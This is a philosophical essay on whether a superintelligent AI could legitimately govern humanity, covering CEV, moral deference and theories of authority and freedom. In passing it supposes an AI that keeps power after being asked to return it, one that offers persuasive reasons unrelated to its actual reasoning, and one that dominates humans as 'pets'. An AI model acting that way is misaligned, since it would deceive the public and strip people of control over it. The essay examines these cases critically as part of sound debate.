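In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should begin by working out what humanity would want if it were wiser. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him, and in a clear sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this wish for box B Fred's volition, to distinguish it from his decision to ask for box A.

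The AI would start from a detailed model of every person alive, including how people change by living and arguing with one another. It would use this model to estimate what all of us would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would then act on the wishes that cohere.

Some of these predictions would be unreliable, so the AI would keep track of how much to trust them. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable a person's wishes are and "muddle" for how much they contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana but complain if nobody offered one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. The AI would consider the strength and consistency of wishes as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and consistent wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled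 preference held by 60 per cent.

The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could grasp, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about building such weightings into the starting program, because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace that program with a better one. Still, the principle is useful for the conclusion about meat, which is extremely distant but might carry some weight as a warning, because following it would only require people to stop doing something.

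Yudkowsky thought that the programmers of a superintelligence would be ordinary people with no right to settle morality for everyone else, and that any short list of principles they wrote would leave out most of what humans value. He wanted the AI to look for practices that people would later be ashamed of, as they are now of slavery, and he wanted nobody to have a reason to fight over who writes the program. He asked what advice he would want al-Qaeda programmers to follow if they feared making a terrible mistake. His answer was that they should consult a wiser version of all humanity instead of their own creed, and he concluded that he should do the same.

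He intended the AI's rule to be temporary. It would first find out what humanity wanted in its place, which could be a constitution, a legislature or no AI at all. He expected people to take over by direct vote as they grew wise enough. He said that the AI's conclusions would have no moral authority, so people could still disagree with them. Before the launch became irrevocable, the programmers might also appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and decide whether to switch the AI off.

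For these reasons Yudkowsky claimed that humanity would never turn its destiny over to an external god. The claim holds only if people's predicted wishes count as their own. Until direct voting began, the AI could overrule the actual Fred whenever it was confident enough that he would regret his choice. Yudkowsky thought that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests, because humans predict one another badly and are too fond of meddling. An AI might well predict better and meddle less, but Fred would have to rely on the AI's prediction about him to know that it had.

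Idealised people may also disagree with one another. Yudkowsky worried that only 20 per cent of humanity might be kind, and that the rest might agree to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He called this a real possibility but still refused to program the AI to prevent it, because programmers who fixed the result in advance would be taking over the world. The only veto he allowed them was to decline to switch the AI on. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

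Forethought gives a more general reason to expect disagreement. Two people who start at the same spot and walk in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Moral reflection may work the same way. Even two people who both concluded that only pleasure matters would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They might also reflect by different methods, one trusting her intuitions and the other trusting simple theories. If values depend on attitudes, nothing else settles these questions. Yudkowsky's procedure therefore seems least likely to give a single answer if values depend on attitudes, which is also when it is most attractive, since a realist could in principle ask the AI for the moral truth and leave human wishes out of it.

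### Agreement or compromise

These differences matter less in governing a city than in deciding how to use a galaxy, and Forethought is mainly concerned with decisions on the larger scale. Its essay is part of *Better Futures*, a series by the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) on how humanity could achieve a great future and not merely survive. *Better Futures* argues that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the possible value. But people who disagree about how to use distant stars could still agree to cure malaria, and an AI that governed for the next fifty years might find many other goals that people share.

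For the longer term, Forethought considers whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. Surprisingly many readers of its drafts thought that, under the right conditions, even a world dictator would work out what was good and do it. By the same reasoning, it would be safe to give everything to one very wise AI. Forethought thinks powerful people are unlikely to converge on the correct view like this, partly because they may not want advice that could overturn their values. Politicians, for example, tend to choose advisers who share their outlook. Similarly, someone might suspect that, after countless years of reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, and still buy their partner a birthday present.

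Great wealth may not make people much more generous either. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. At a 5 per cent return, their wealth would earn $800 billion a year, so their giving equals roughly 6 per cent of that income.

Compromise seems more promising to Forethought, even if only a minority finds the correct view. For example, most people might want a pleasant and fairly conventional utopia, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and left the other galaxies to the minority, each group could get nearly everything it wanted. Bargaining is much less useful to groups that want the same thing for incompatible purposes, such as worshipping different gods. It can also turn into extortion, because someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat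 them unless people who do care give in to their demands. MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. After studying these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

The dispute affects which handovers could be acceptable. If wise minds converge, it hardly matters how many of them share power. If they don't, a good outcome probably requires several parties with different values, each with something to bargain with. Forethought counts concentrated power among the main obstacles to such an outcome. Handing control to one AI with a settled view of the good would leave it nobody to bargain with. Handing control to many systems, each acting for different people, might avoid that problem. Since nobody knows whether wise minds converge, an arrangement that works only if they do seems reckless.

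### Taking a moral answer on trust

Even if the AI is right about meat, philosophers disagree about whether people should simply take its word. Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses a similar case with a friend in place of the AI. Most people see nothing wrong with trusting a friend about whether animals can suffer, but it seems odd to trust her that eating them is wrong. Hills thinks the friend can pass on moral knowledge but not moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, pick out the facts that explain why it is wrong, and reason from the facts to that conclusion. They can also do this for similar cases.

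People who took the AI's word would have none of these abilities. They would know not to eat a cow, but they couldn't work out whether the same reasons applied to oysters or to meat grown from cells, so they would have to ask the AI about each new case.

Hills also thinks that an act has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. In Immanuel Kant's example, a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of self-interest does the right thing, but not for the right reason. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he has not grasped what is wrong with cheating. Julia Markovits replies that a patient who takes medicine on a doctor's advice seems to act for a good reason. Hills answers that the doctor has expertise the patient lacks, and that there is a similar difference between a moral adviser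 and the person who follows the advice.

But Hills does not think people should always refuse to defer. A person who cannot stop at one glass of wine should not imitate someone who can. Likewise, a person with poor moral judgement may do better by following good advice. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to her, goes further and argues that relying on moral testimony may be less than ideal without being bad. It also doubts that people would understand more by disregarding reliable advice. That doubt seems right in the case of the AI's conclusion, because residents who ignored it would understand the ethics of meat no better than before.

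In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath treats the oddness of moral deference as a problem for realists. People readily defer to experts about facts that are hard to discover. If some moral facts are hard to discover, some people should be better at finding them, and relying on those people should seem as normal as relying on a geographer. Moral deference may seem odd partly because moral experts are hard to identify, since nobody accredits them and they disagree with one another. Hills doubts that this is the full explanation, because people have the same grounds for doubting their own moral judgement and still think it important to use it.

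Another explanation, from *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, is that people are suspicious of deferring to a peer, somebody no better placed than they are to know the answer. On that account, deferring to an AI might stop seeming odd once people were sure that it was far better placed, but it would be hard to make them sure. Geographers can show they are right by pointing to rivers that anyone can visit. An AI could point out that it condemns slavery, but this would show only that it shares an opinion most people already hold. An AI might also be worse placed than people in some respects. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* criticises Hills for neglecting how important first-hand experience is to moral understanding, and an AI may never have been hungry or afraid.

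Paulina Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) argues that moral deference is not especially odd, because people do it all the time to act rightly. In one example, a couple planning a wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents. They don't trust themselves to be impartial, because they will have to pay whatever the parents don't. Thinking about it longer might only help them talk themselves out of good advice. Many of the people who would have to judge the AI's conclusion enjoy eating meat, so they have a similar reason to distrust their own judgement.

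Sliwa thinks that trusting a friend about whether eating meat is wrong seems bad because the question is controversial, not because it is moral. Intelligent and well-informed people disagree about it, so an arbitrary friend is not a reliable guide, just as the owner of a disputed Monet cannot settle whether it is genuine by picking one expert. An AI that was clearly a better judge than all the people who disagree would not have this problem. But if two equally capable systems from different companies disagreed about meat, residents would have the same problem as the Monet's owner.

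Sliwa's defence covers advice but not a full handover. She describes Maria, who has no confidence in herself and lets her husband make all her moral decisions. Sliwa finds this very troubling, because Maria is no longer using his opinion to help her decide and seems to have given up her agency. A resident who hears the AI's conclusion, believes it and stops buying meat is still deciding for herself, like the couple with the wedding. Residents who let the AI make all such decisions and no longer form their own views are more like Maria.

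A resident might reasonably act on the AI's conclusion even if she is far from certain of it. Forethought puts the number of land animals slaughtered in factory farms at over 70 billion as of 2025. If the AI is right and she waits until she understands why, she keeps taking part in an enormous wrong, whereas acting on a mistaken conclusion only means giving up some meals she would have enjoyed. The same reasoning supports much more caution when an AI concludes that something people now forbid is permissible. Suppose it concluded, by an argument nobody could follow, that killing lonely people painlessly does no harm. Acting on that conclusion would be monstrous if it were mistaken, and very little would be lost by ignoring it if it were true.

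## Whether better decisions would give an AI the right to rule

A person can accept an AI's conclusion about meat and still choose her own dinner. Governments do more than give advice. They issue commands, and they fine or imprison people who disobey. An AI that governed would therefore need legitimacy, the moral right to rule, and it is tempting to think that ruling well would be enough to give it that right. The argument has three premises:

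1. An AI would make better decisions than the people and institutions that make them now.
2. People have good reason to follow whoever makes better decisions.
3. Anyone whom people have good reason to follow has a right to rule them.

If all three are true, the AI has the right to rule. Nobody yet knows whether the first will be true, but the argument has a problem even if it is. A chess beginner has good reason to copy a grandmaster's openings, for example, but the grandmaster has no right to fine her for playing something else.

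### Air traffic control and abortion law

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the argument its most careful form in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and later revised and defended it in *The Problem of Authority*. He asked how it could ever make sense to subject one's will to somebody else's, and answered that authorities exist to serve the people under them. According to his "normal justification thesis", a ruler normally has authority over someone who would act better on the reasons she already has by following the ruler's orders than by deciding for herself.

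Air traffic control is a good example of this. A pilot approaching a busy airport already has reasons to land safely and keep away from other planes. The controller can see forty aircraft on a screen, while the pilot can see two or three. If the controller tells her to descend to 4,000 feet, she will do better by descending than by working out the best height herself. She also shouldn't treat the order as one more consideration to weigh against her own opinion. The controller has already taken her reasons into account, and if every pilot reconsidered every order, having a controller would make nobody safer. Raz therefore thought that a legitimate order replaces people's own judgement about what the reasons that already apply to them require.

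Pilots already take orders of this kind from a machine. On 1 July 2002, two planes were heading for each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. An automatic collision-avoidance system told one crew to climb, but a controller in Zurich told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The other crew obeyed their own system and also descended. The collision killed all 71 people on board. International rules now tell pilots to follow the automatic system if a controller contradicts it. Raz's thesis gives a fairly clear answer here because pilots all want to avoid collisions, the machine has one narrow task, and anybody can count crashes.

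Suppose that an AI has run a country's airspace flawlessly for ten years and now announces what the abortion law should be. To apply Raz's thesis, people would need to know which reasons a good abortion law should serve. Some citizens think that a fetus has a right to life from conception, and others think that a woman's right to control her own body is decisive. They disagree about what the law is for, whereas pilots who disagree about how to avoid a crash still share that aim. If moral realism is true, the AI might know which citizens are right, and people might then act better on their real reasons by obeying it. But Raz also thought that people must be able to tell whether an authority is legitimate. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, describes this as a requirement that they can form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy, and criticises Raz's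 account for relying on it. Ten years without a plane crash would not give people reliable grounds for believing that the AI was right about abortion.

Raz also limited his thesis to cases where acting on the right reasons matters more than deciding for oneself. People should choose their own friends and spouses, even if a matchmaker would choose better. Many people would say the same of ending a pregnancy, in which case the AI would have no right to forbid it, even if it correctly identified a particular woman's choice as a mistake. An opponent of abortion would answer that a second life is at stake, so the decision is not hers alone. Whether Raz's limit protects the woman therefore depends on whether the decision is hers alone, which is what the country disagrees about.

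Authority of Raz's kind also varies by person and subject. He accepted that an expert pharmacologist might not have to defer to the government about drug safety, because she can judge it as well as the government can. An AI that passed his test would have authority over most people about flood barriers, over fewer about medicine, and perhaps over nobody about abortion. This is much narrower than the general power to make law that a state claims over everyone in its territory.

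Some philosophers think the thesis omits something political authority needs. Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that it fails to capture what makes a democracy legitimate, and Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that it cannot explain where democratic authority comes from. *Political Authority and Expertise* quotes a critic who thinks that a person's orders can replace our own judgement only if we stand in a relation of accountability with that person. On that view, the controller's authority comes partly from a system in which pilots can complain, inquiries can assign blame and controllers can lose their licences.

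Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that Raz's account is still the most promising one for a defender of AI rule, because people need only judge the AI's record, not understand its reasoning. But Rost thinks that judging the record becomes very hard if the AI is far more capable than its subjects. Its decisions would change so much that nobody could say what would have happened without them, and it could anticipate and influence the statistics that people used to judge it. In the city with the paper veto, for example, no one knows what budget an ordinary council would have passed in the fifteenth year, and the system itself produces most of the figures.

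### Being right and being the boss

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what the government should do, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even the best surgeon needs the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to the government they live under.

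Estlund uses the example of the pope to explain what else rulers need. Even if the pope really does have access to God's will, and atheists are therefore mistaken, it still seems wrong to coerce them on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Estlund concludes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, including some false ones. Some points of view don't qualify. People who think their own race should rule the others would reject any principle of equality, but he gives their objection no weight.

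Estlund still gives knowledge a role. He thinks we prefer voting to tossing a coin partly because we expect it to produce better decisions. Fairness alone wouldn't explain the preference, since a coin toss also gives everybody an equal chance and is much cheaper. He compares democracy to trial by jury. After a fair trial, a jailer who privately knows that a prisoner is innocent may not let him go, and a vigilante may not punish a man whom the jury acquitted. The verdict has this force because trials tend to find the truth, even though they sometimes fail. Similarly, he thinks democratic laws bind people, within limits, because democracy tends to make good decisions and does so better than any other procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view. He allows that a procedure that isn't acceptable to all of them might be more accurate.

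So an AI could be more accurate than democracy and still have no right to replace it. But this objection depends on reasonable doubts that could disappear. After forty years of excellent flood forecasts, it might be unreasonable to deny that the AI knows more about floods than anyone else. People are much less likely to agree that it has better judgement about abortion, because they judge a moral adviser partly by the advice. A Catholic who learned that the AI approved of abortion would take this as evidence of poor moral judgement, and a supporter of abortion rights would react the same way if it disapproved.

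Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that this reply does not block every form of rule by the knowledgeable. One reason is that the people who know best could differ from one decision to the next instead of forming a fixed elite, and it may be easier to agree on who knows most about drains than on who is wisest overall. This strengthens the case for giving AI systems particular jobs much more than the case for a general handover, because somebody still has to decide which system gets which job and what to do when two jobs conflict.

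In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff rejects rule by experts without assuming that authority requires general acceptance. He argues that an expert's authority can be justified only as a way to compensate for the subject's own unreliability or similar shortcomings. The justification therefore fails if a subject who adopts a policy of obeying runs into problems much like those the expert was supposed to solve. This would seem to me a more damaging objection to rule by AI than one based on general acceptance if choosing which system to obey were as difficult as it looks.

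A person who cannot reliably judge abortion laws would have to judge which of several AI systems to obey on abortion, and notice if the one she chose began to make bad decisions.

Refusing to accept an authority can be wrong, however. Estlund observes that philosophers who base authority on consent let some conditions, such as threats, cancel a person's consent, but never let anything cancel a refusal. In his book, he imagines a flight attendant who takes charge after a crash and tells an uninjured passenger to help. If the passenger refuses, he acts wrongly and is under her authority just as if he had agreed. A defender of handover could say the same about an AI that was the only thing able to stop a pandemic. That is plausible while the pandemic lasts. But the flight attendant's authority is limited to the care of the injured and ends when the ambulances arrive, so the comparison doesn't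 support giving an AI general or permanent control.

### Incompetent voters and impartial machines

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he compares voters to a jury. If a jury convicts a man after ignoring the evidence, or because its members dislike his religion, he can fairly object that nobody should lose his freedom that way. Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint against ignorant or irrational voters, because elections also impose serious consequences on people who cannot escape them. In *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a post on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan describes Brennan as concluding that such voters should not be allowed to vote, and that epistocracy is at least less unjust than universal suffrage.

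Brennan answers the charge that he confuses experts with bosses by claiming that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling others, not that knowledge entitles anyone to rule. This avoids the fallacy, but it also makes his argument less useful for justifying rule by AI. A competent jury doesn't lose its right to decide because a better jury is sitting in the next courtroom. Likewise, if human voters or legislators are competent enough, nobody has a complaint against them just because a far more competent AI exists.

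The standard for competence could rise, though. Suppose human juries wrongly convict 30 of every 1,000 innocent defendants and an AI wrongly convicts one. An innocent defendant facing a human jury might reasonably feel that the court was risking his freedom to preserve a tradition. Brennan's argument is strongest in cases like this, where there is a fact about who committed the crime and later evidence can sometimes reveal it. It is weaker for legislation, where people disagree about what would count as a mistake.

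Critics of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, usually object that the rulers would favour themselves. People who pass a political knowledge test tend to be richer and better educated than people who fail it, and might make laws that suit them. An AI has no property or relatives to favour. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no human group had shown the knowledge and virtue such rulers would need, and Rost notes that a superintelligence might appear to meet the knowledge requirement.

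Automation might also reduce prejudice. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automated decisions protect minorities by limiting officials' discretion. Zarsky suspects that privileged people dislike such systems because they expect a human official to be biased in their favour. Danaher doesn't endorse the argument, since programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful designers might filter some of them out.

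The record so far is not very encouraging. Several American jurisdictions have used a program called COMPAS to predict which defendants will reoffend. Rost recounts that an investigation found large racial disparities in its predictions, and that later research found it predicted no better than untrained volunteers with a little information. COMPAS is far cruder than a current AI model, so we can infer little from its accuracy about what an AI government would achieve. The way it concentrates power is more relevant. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, points out that the head of the company behind it could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by asking engineers to change its definition of fairness. A prejudiced judge, by contrast, affects one courtroom, and a defendant can appeal to another judge who may not share the prejudice.

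An AI without personal interests can still serve somebody else's. It could also have aims of its own that conflict with people's, which is a failure of alignment rather than fairness. If its developers solved both problems, it would be less open to the objection about self-interest than any human elite has been, but the question of who authorized it to rule would remain.

### Good government by outsiders

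Colonial rulers often justified their power by claiming to be more competent to govern than their subjects. John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, wrote in *On Liberty* that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement. The company's officials judged for themselves whether their subjects had improved. Most colonial governments are easy to condemn without appealing to self-government because they were violent and exploitative, but an outsider who governs well is a harder case.

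The political theorist Anna Stilz, whose work includes *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), considers the Allied occupation of Germany after the Second World War. Most people think that if the occupiers had annexed the territory instead of returning it, they would have wronged the Germans, even if they had governed justly and respected everyone's rights. Stilz explains this by people's interest in political autonomy. People who live under institutions that they helped to make, and can recognise as their own, are not simply subject to an outside force. Institutions that someone else imposes on them do not serve this interest, even if those institutions are just and produce the same laws.

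In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), Lea Ypi argues instead that colonialism is wrong because it creates and upholds a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation. The colonisers decide how both peoples will live together, and the colonised have to accept it. On her account, the two peoples need not separate to remedy this, since they could in principle form a single association on equal terms.

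These explanations have different implications for AI. Under colonial rule, settlers usually had rights and influence that the colonised lacked. Under an AI that nobody controlled, all humans would equally lack influence, so no group of people would have power over any other. If Ypi's objection is about equality among humans, such an AI might meet it better than many democracies do. But if the AI counts as a party to the association, the terms are about as unequal as they could be, because it decides and everyone else complies. Whether the objection applies to an AI ruler therefore depends largely on whether that ruler is more like a foreign governor or an impersonal set of rules.

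Stilz's explanation applies more directly, because people can lack a role in shaping their institutions whether or not another person has one. Very few humans take part in building an AI, which weakens the argument that its laws would be ours, unlike a foreign governor's, because humans built it and trained it on human writing. To a farmer in Kenya, an AI from a Californian company would be nearly as foreign as a governor from London. Even a people that had built its own AI would be like a child whose parents had planned her whole life without her.

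An AI might learn what people want so accurately that its decisions would in effect be theirs. In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), a computer called Multivac questions a single voter and works out the result of the whole election. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that even a sophisticated system of this kind shouldn't replace voting, although voting represents the collective will imperfectly. Legitimacy, it argues, depends on informed consent and on equal shares in a system of collective control, which better predictions would not provide. *Public Conception of Political Authority* distinguishes officials who act "for us" from officials who act "in our name", whose rules reflect our perspective and are our responsibility. If Multivac started an unjust war because it had correctly predicted that voters would want one, it would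 be odd to blame the voters, who had never been asked.

Self-government is not always worth the harm it allows. Suppose that an elected flood board would let 200 people drown over the next decade and an AI would let 20 drown. Few residents would accept 180 more deaths to keep the right to make their own mistakes. But they could put the AI in charge of the flood barriers and still elect all their other officials. The colonial analogy is a strong argument against a general and permanent handover, but a very weak one against automating a flood barrier when residents have chosen to do so and can take back control. The analogy is also much weaker if people regard the AI's government as their own, although, as with the city that had no veto for thirty years, it would be difficult to tell whether they had chosen this view or merely adapted.

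### Reasons that people can follow

Lazar asks what any power that governs people is for, how its holders use it, and who they are. Making good decisions addresses only the first question. He thinks the right to exercise power comes from being authorised, through democratic processes, by the people subject to it, and that competence alone doesn't give anyone that right. He also thinks rulers have a duty to explain themselves, because the people who authorise a power set limits on it and need to be able to tell whether its holders have kept within them.

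In one of Lazar's examples, a town wants 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random, notifies them in secret and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up a wrapper that somebody else dropped. He may be a constable, but neither you nor anyone else can check. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constables authority, because authority depends partly on people being able to recognise it.

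Under his requirement, rulers owe explanations mainly to the political community, though also to the person a decision affects, and they need not explain every decision. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to determine that the system is working within its limits and that the right people are in charge of it. An AI that set a city's budget could perhaps meet this standard if its rules were public and independent experts could check that it followed them.

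Danaher asks somewhat more of legitimate procedures, arguing that they must let people take part in decisions and understand them. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. His example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so books may sit beside kitchen scales. This wastes less room, but workers cannot find anything without directions from the software. They understand the system's purpose but could not run it. He fears that public decisions will go the same way as governments adopt one useful system after another, until nobody can follow how they interact.

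Danaher argues that a state that treats people as moral equals must let them examine the factors behind its decisions, and that it isn't enough for them to know roughly what a system does, such as picking out likely tax evaders. That standard may be too high. Hardly any citizens can examine the models that a central bank uses to set interest rates, and few people call the bank illegitimate for that reason. They rely on economists who understand the models and argue about them in public. An AI government might lack this check, since there might be no outside economists able to argue with it.

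Rost distinguishes merely opaque reasoning from reasoning that humans cannot comprehend. COMPAS was opaque because its developer kept it secret. When a defendant challenged its use in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it only with warnings about its limits. Disclosure or better research tools could fix that kind of opacity, but they could not help if an AI's reasoning used ideas that no human could grasp. Rost thinks an AI forced to reason only in ways humans can follow would lose the advantage that made people want it to govern.

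That last claim needs qualifying. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as when a mathematician follows a proof that she could never have discovered. An AI might likewise reach a policy in a way that people can't understand, then defend it with reasons they can assess. But it might choose those reasons to persuade, and they might have little to do with why it picked the policy. That wouldn't matter for a proof, which is valid however its author found it, but the case for a new tax depends on facts and forecasts that citizens may be unable to check.

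*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), a recent reply to Danaher, questions whether the standards for human rulers apply to algorithms. It argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of rulers' duties to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have duties of this kind. It concludes that critics need a new account of what makes rule by algorithms illegitimate. The paper may be right that software cannot betray voters, but the ministers who install it have duties to the public, and they could not escape those duties by handing power to software.

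These arguments concern whether an AI would have a right to rule. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) considers whether people would believe it had one. He thinks even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, just as social media companies faced anger about who had put them in charge, although they gave people many new ways to speak. He recommends that those who run such systems publish stable principles, explain important decisions in short, plain letters, and give people a reliable way to challenge them. These measures can make power less arbitrary. But Abiri thinks Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, shows their limits, because fair procedures do not explain why a company should hold such power over public speech.

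### The comparison with autocracy

In the post that NDTV Profit reprinted, Amodei claims that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI." He notes that defenders of autocracy have promised better, faster or more decisive government since ancient times. He doubts they were right, but says even if they were, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security.

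The case against autocracy has usually included other arguments, some of which do not apply to AI. Autocrats often decide badly because frightened officials hide bad news from them. They spend public money on staying in power, and their deaths can start civil wars. The economist Amartya Sen observed that famines do not occur in functioning democracies, partly because a free press reports hunger early and governments that ignore it lose elections. An aligned AI might learn about a bad harvest before journalists did and not need to spend public money on staying in power. Someone who opposes autocracy only because autocrats govern badly would have to judge the AI on its results.

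*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) makes the same distinction in a narrower dispute, over whether experts or the public should decide which values an AI has. Some reasons for preferring the public are instrumental, such as the fear that experts would make inequality worse. Others would hold even if the experts produced better results. The paper criticizes supporters of democracy for not always making clear which kind of reason they are giving. Amodei is fairly clear that his case rests on legitimacy and self-determination, the parts that transfer best to AI. However, "word for word" is a stronger claim than he needs.

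If his "never" means that elected politicians must make every important decision, it also rules out what most democracies already do. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates because politicians are tempted to cut them before elections. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies, usually for no more than six months. In the traditional account that Rost cites, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, won his war within sixteen days and resigned. But Amodei can accept these examples, since a people that lends out a power on its own terms has not given up self-determination. A central bank has a limited task, its governors answer questions from legislators who can get independent advice, and parliament can change the bank's mandate.

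A defender of AI rule could ask for the same arrangement that central bankers have, and would have a good case, provided that people could still judge the results and take the power back. But this would be delegation, so the AI's authority would come from the people who appointed it, and its competence would be a reason to appoint it. An AI that claimed the right to keep the job after they had asked for it back would need an argument other than its competence.

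## Freedom under a benevolent AI

An AI that refused to give power back would plainly be taking away people's freedom. It is harder to say whether people would be free under a benevolent AI that nobody could stop. Suppose it governs a country for fifty years and interferes with people only to stop the theft and violence that every government forbids. It could close the newspapers or empty the bank accounts at any time, but it never does.

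People ruled by a benevolent AI are free in the sense best known from Isaiah Berlin's lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). Berlin used "negative liberty" for the absence of obstacles imposed by other people, and by that measure the AI's subjects are about as free as anyone has ever been. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say they are not free at all, because they can do what they like only as long as the AI lets them.

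### The slave of a kind master

Pettit calls his account republican, after the Roman republic. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) explains that for the Romans a slave was the clearest case of an unfree person, however much latitude his master gave him. Even if a master let his slave spend each day exactly as a free man would, the master could withdraw that permission whenever his mood changed, so the slave would have a reason to keep him happy that a free man doesn't have. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the republican account to AI, reports that the account's supporters think Berlin's categories overlook this kind of unfreedom.

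In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit set three conditions for domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, can do so arbitrarily, and can do so in choices the other is in a position to make. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it and deceiving someone about it. Power is arbitrary if the people subject to it cannot control how it is used, and Pettit's later work calls such power "uncontrolled". The choices that matter most are basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and changing jobs. An employer who could sack a worker for criticising the government meets all three conditions, even if he lets her say what she likes.

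People can also face interference without being dominated. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) repeats Pettit's example of a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When he asks for it that evening and she refuses, she interferes on his terms. If she kept it because she had decided that he drank too much, she would dominate him, even if she meant well. Pettit can therefore accept taxes and criminal law, provided that citizens control the state that imposes them.

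Defenders of negative liberty, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think they can explain what is wrong with the slave's situation without a new idea of freedom. The kind master may turn nasty and interfere, and the slave can't both speak his mind and count on his afternoons at the baths. On this view, the slave's loss of freedom shrinks as his master becomes more reliable. Pettit answers that the master's power is a separate ground for complaint, however unlikely he is to use it. This disagreement made little practical difference for actual slaves, because no human master was perfectly reliable, but it is crucial for an aligned AI, because alignment is supposed to bring the probability of unwelcome interference close to zero.

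### Keeping people as pets

In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky," he went on, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people have since worked on making sure that a powerful AI would treat us well. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that they have missed what is wrong with being a pet, because even an AI that treated us well would be our master.

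Sparrow starts from his opponents' own belief that a superintelligence would outwit any attempt to restrain it, which means it could interfere in human affairs at will. That belief is why they want to make it friendly. Making it friendly would change its goals without reducing its power to interfere. On Pettit's account, a power to interfere that people cannot check is domination even if its holder never uses it. A friendly superintelligence would therefore dominate humanity, and people would be no freer than the kind master's slave. Sparrow concludes that if AI research might produce a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do the research at all.

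*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024), a reply to Sparrow, uses the example of boarding a plane to explain why Sparrow's argument matters. Passengers accept a small risk of a crash because they will probably arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they could refuse to board without knowing the odds of a crash. Similarly, if Sparrow is right that even the best outcome of building superintelligence is bad, people may not need to know how likely the worst outcome is to decide against building it.

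People in the technology industry make the same comparison with pets. Luck quotes Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who said in 2015, "We want to be the family pet". Others find the idea alarming. Fortune (2024) reports that the media executive Ari Emanuel recalled Elon Musk telling him to think about his relationship with his dogs, then saying, "You're the dog to the AI". TweakTown's *Elon Musk on AI* describes Musk talking to the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson about people as pet Labradors. In November 2026, Sam Altman said, "I don't want to be a Labrador", according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. He added that people should keep the ability to make decisions, invent things and shape their own future. A generous AI might leave people free to decide and invent a great deal, but Sparrow would still object if it could take that freedom away.

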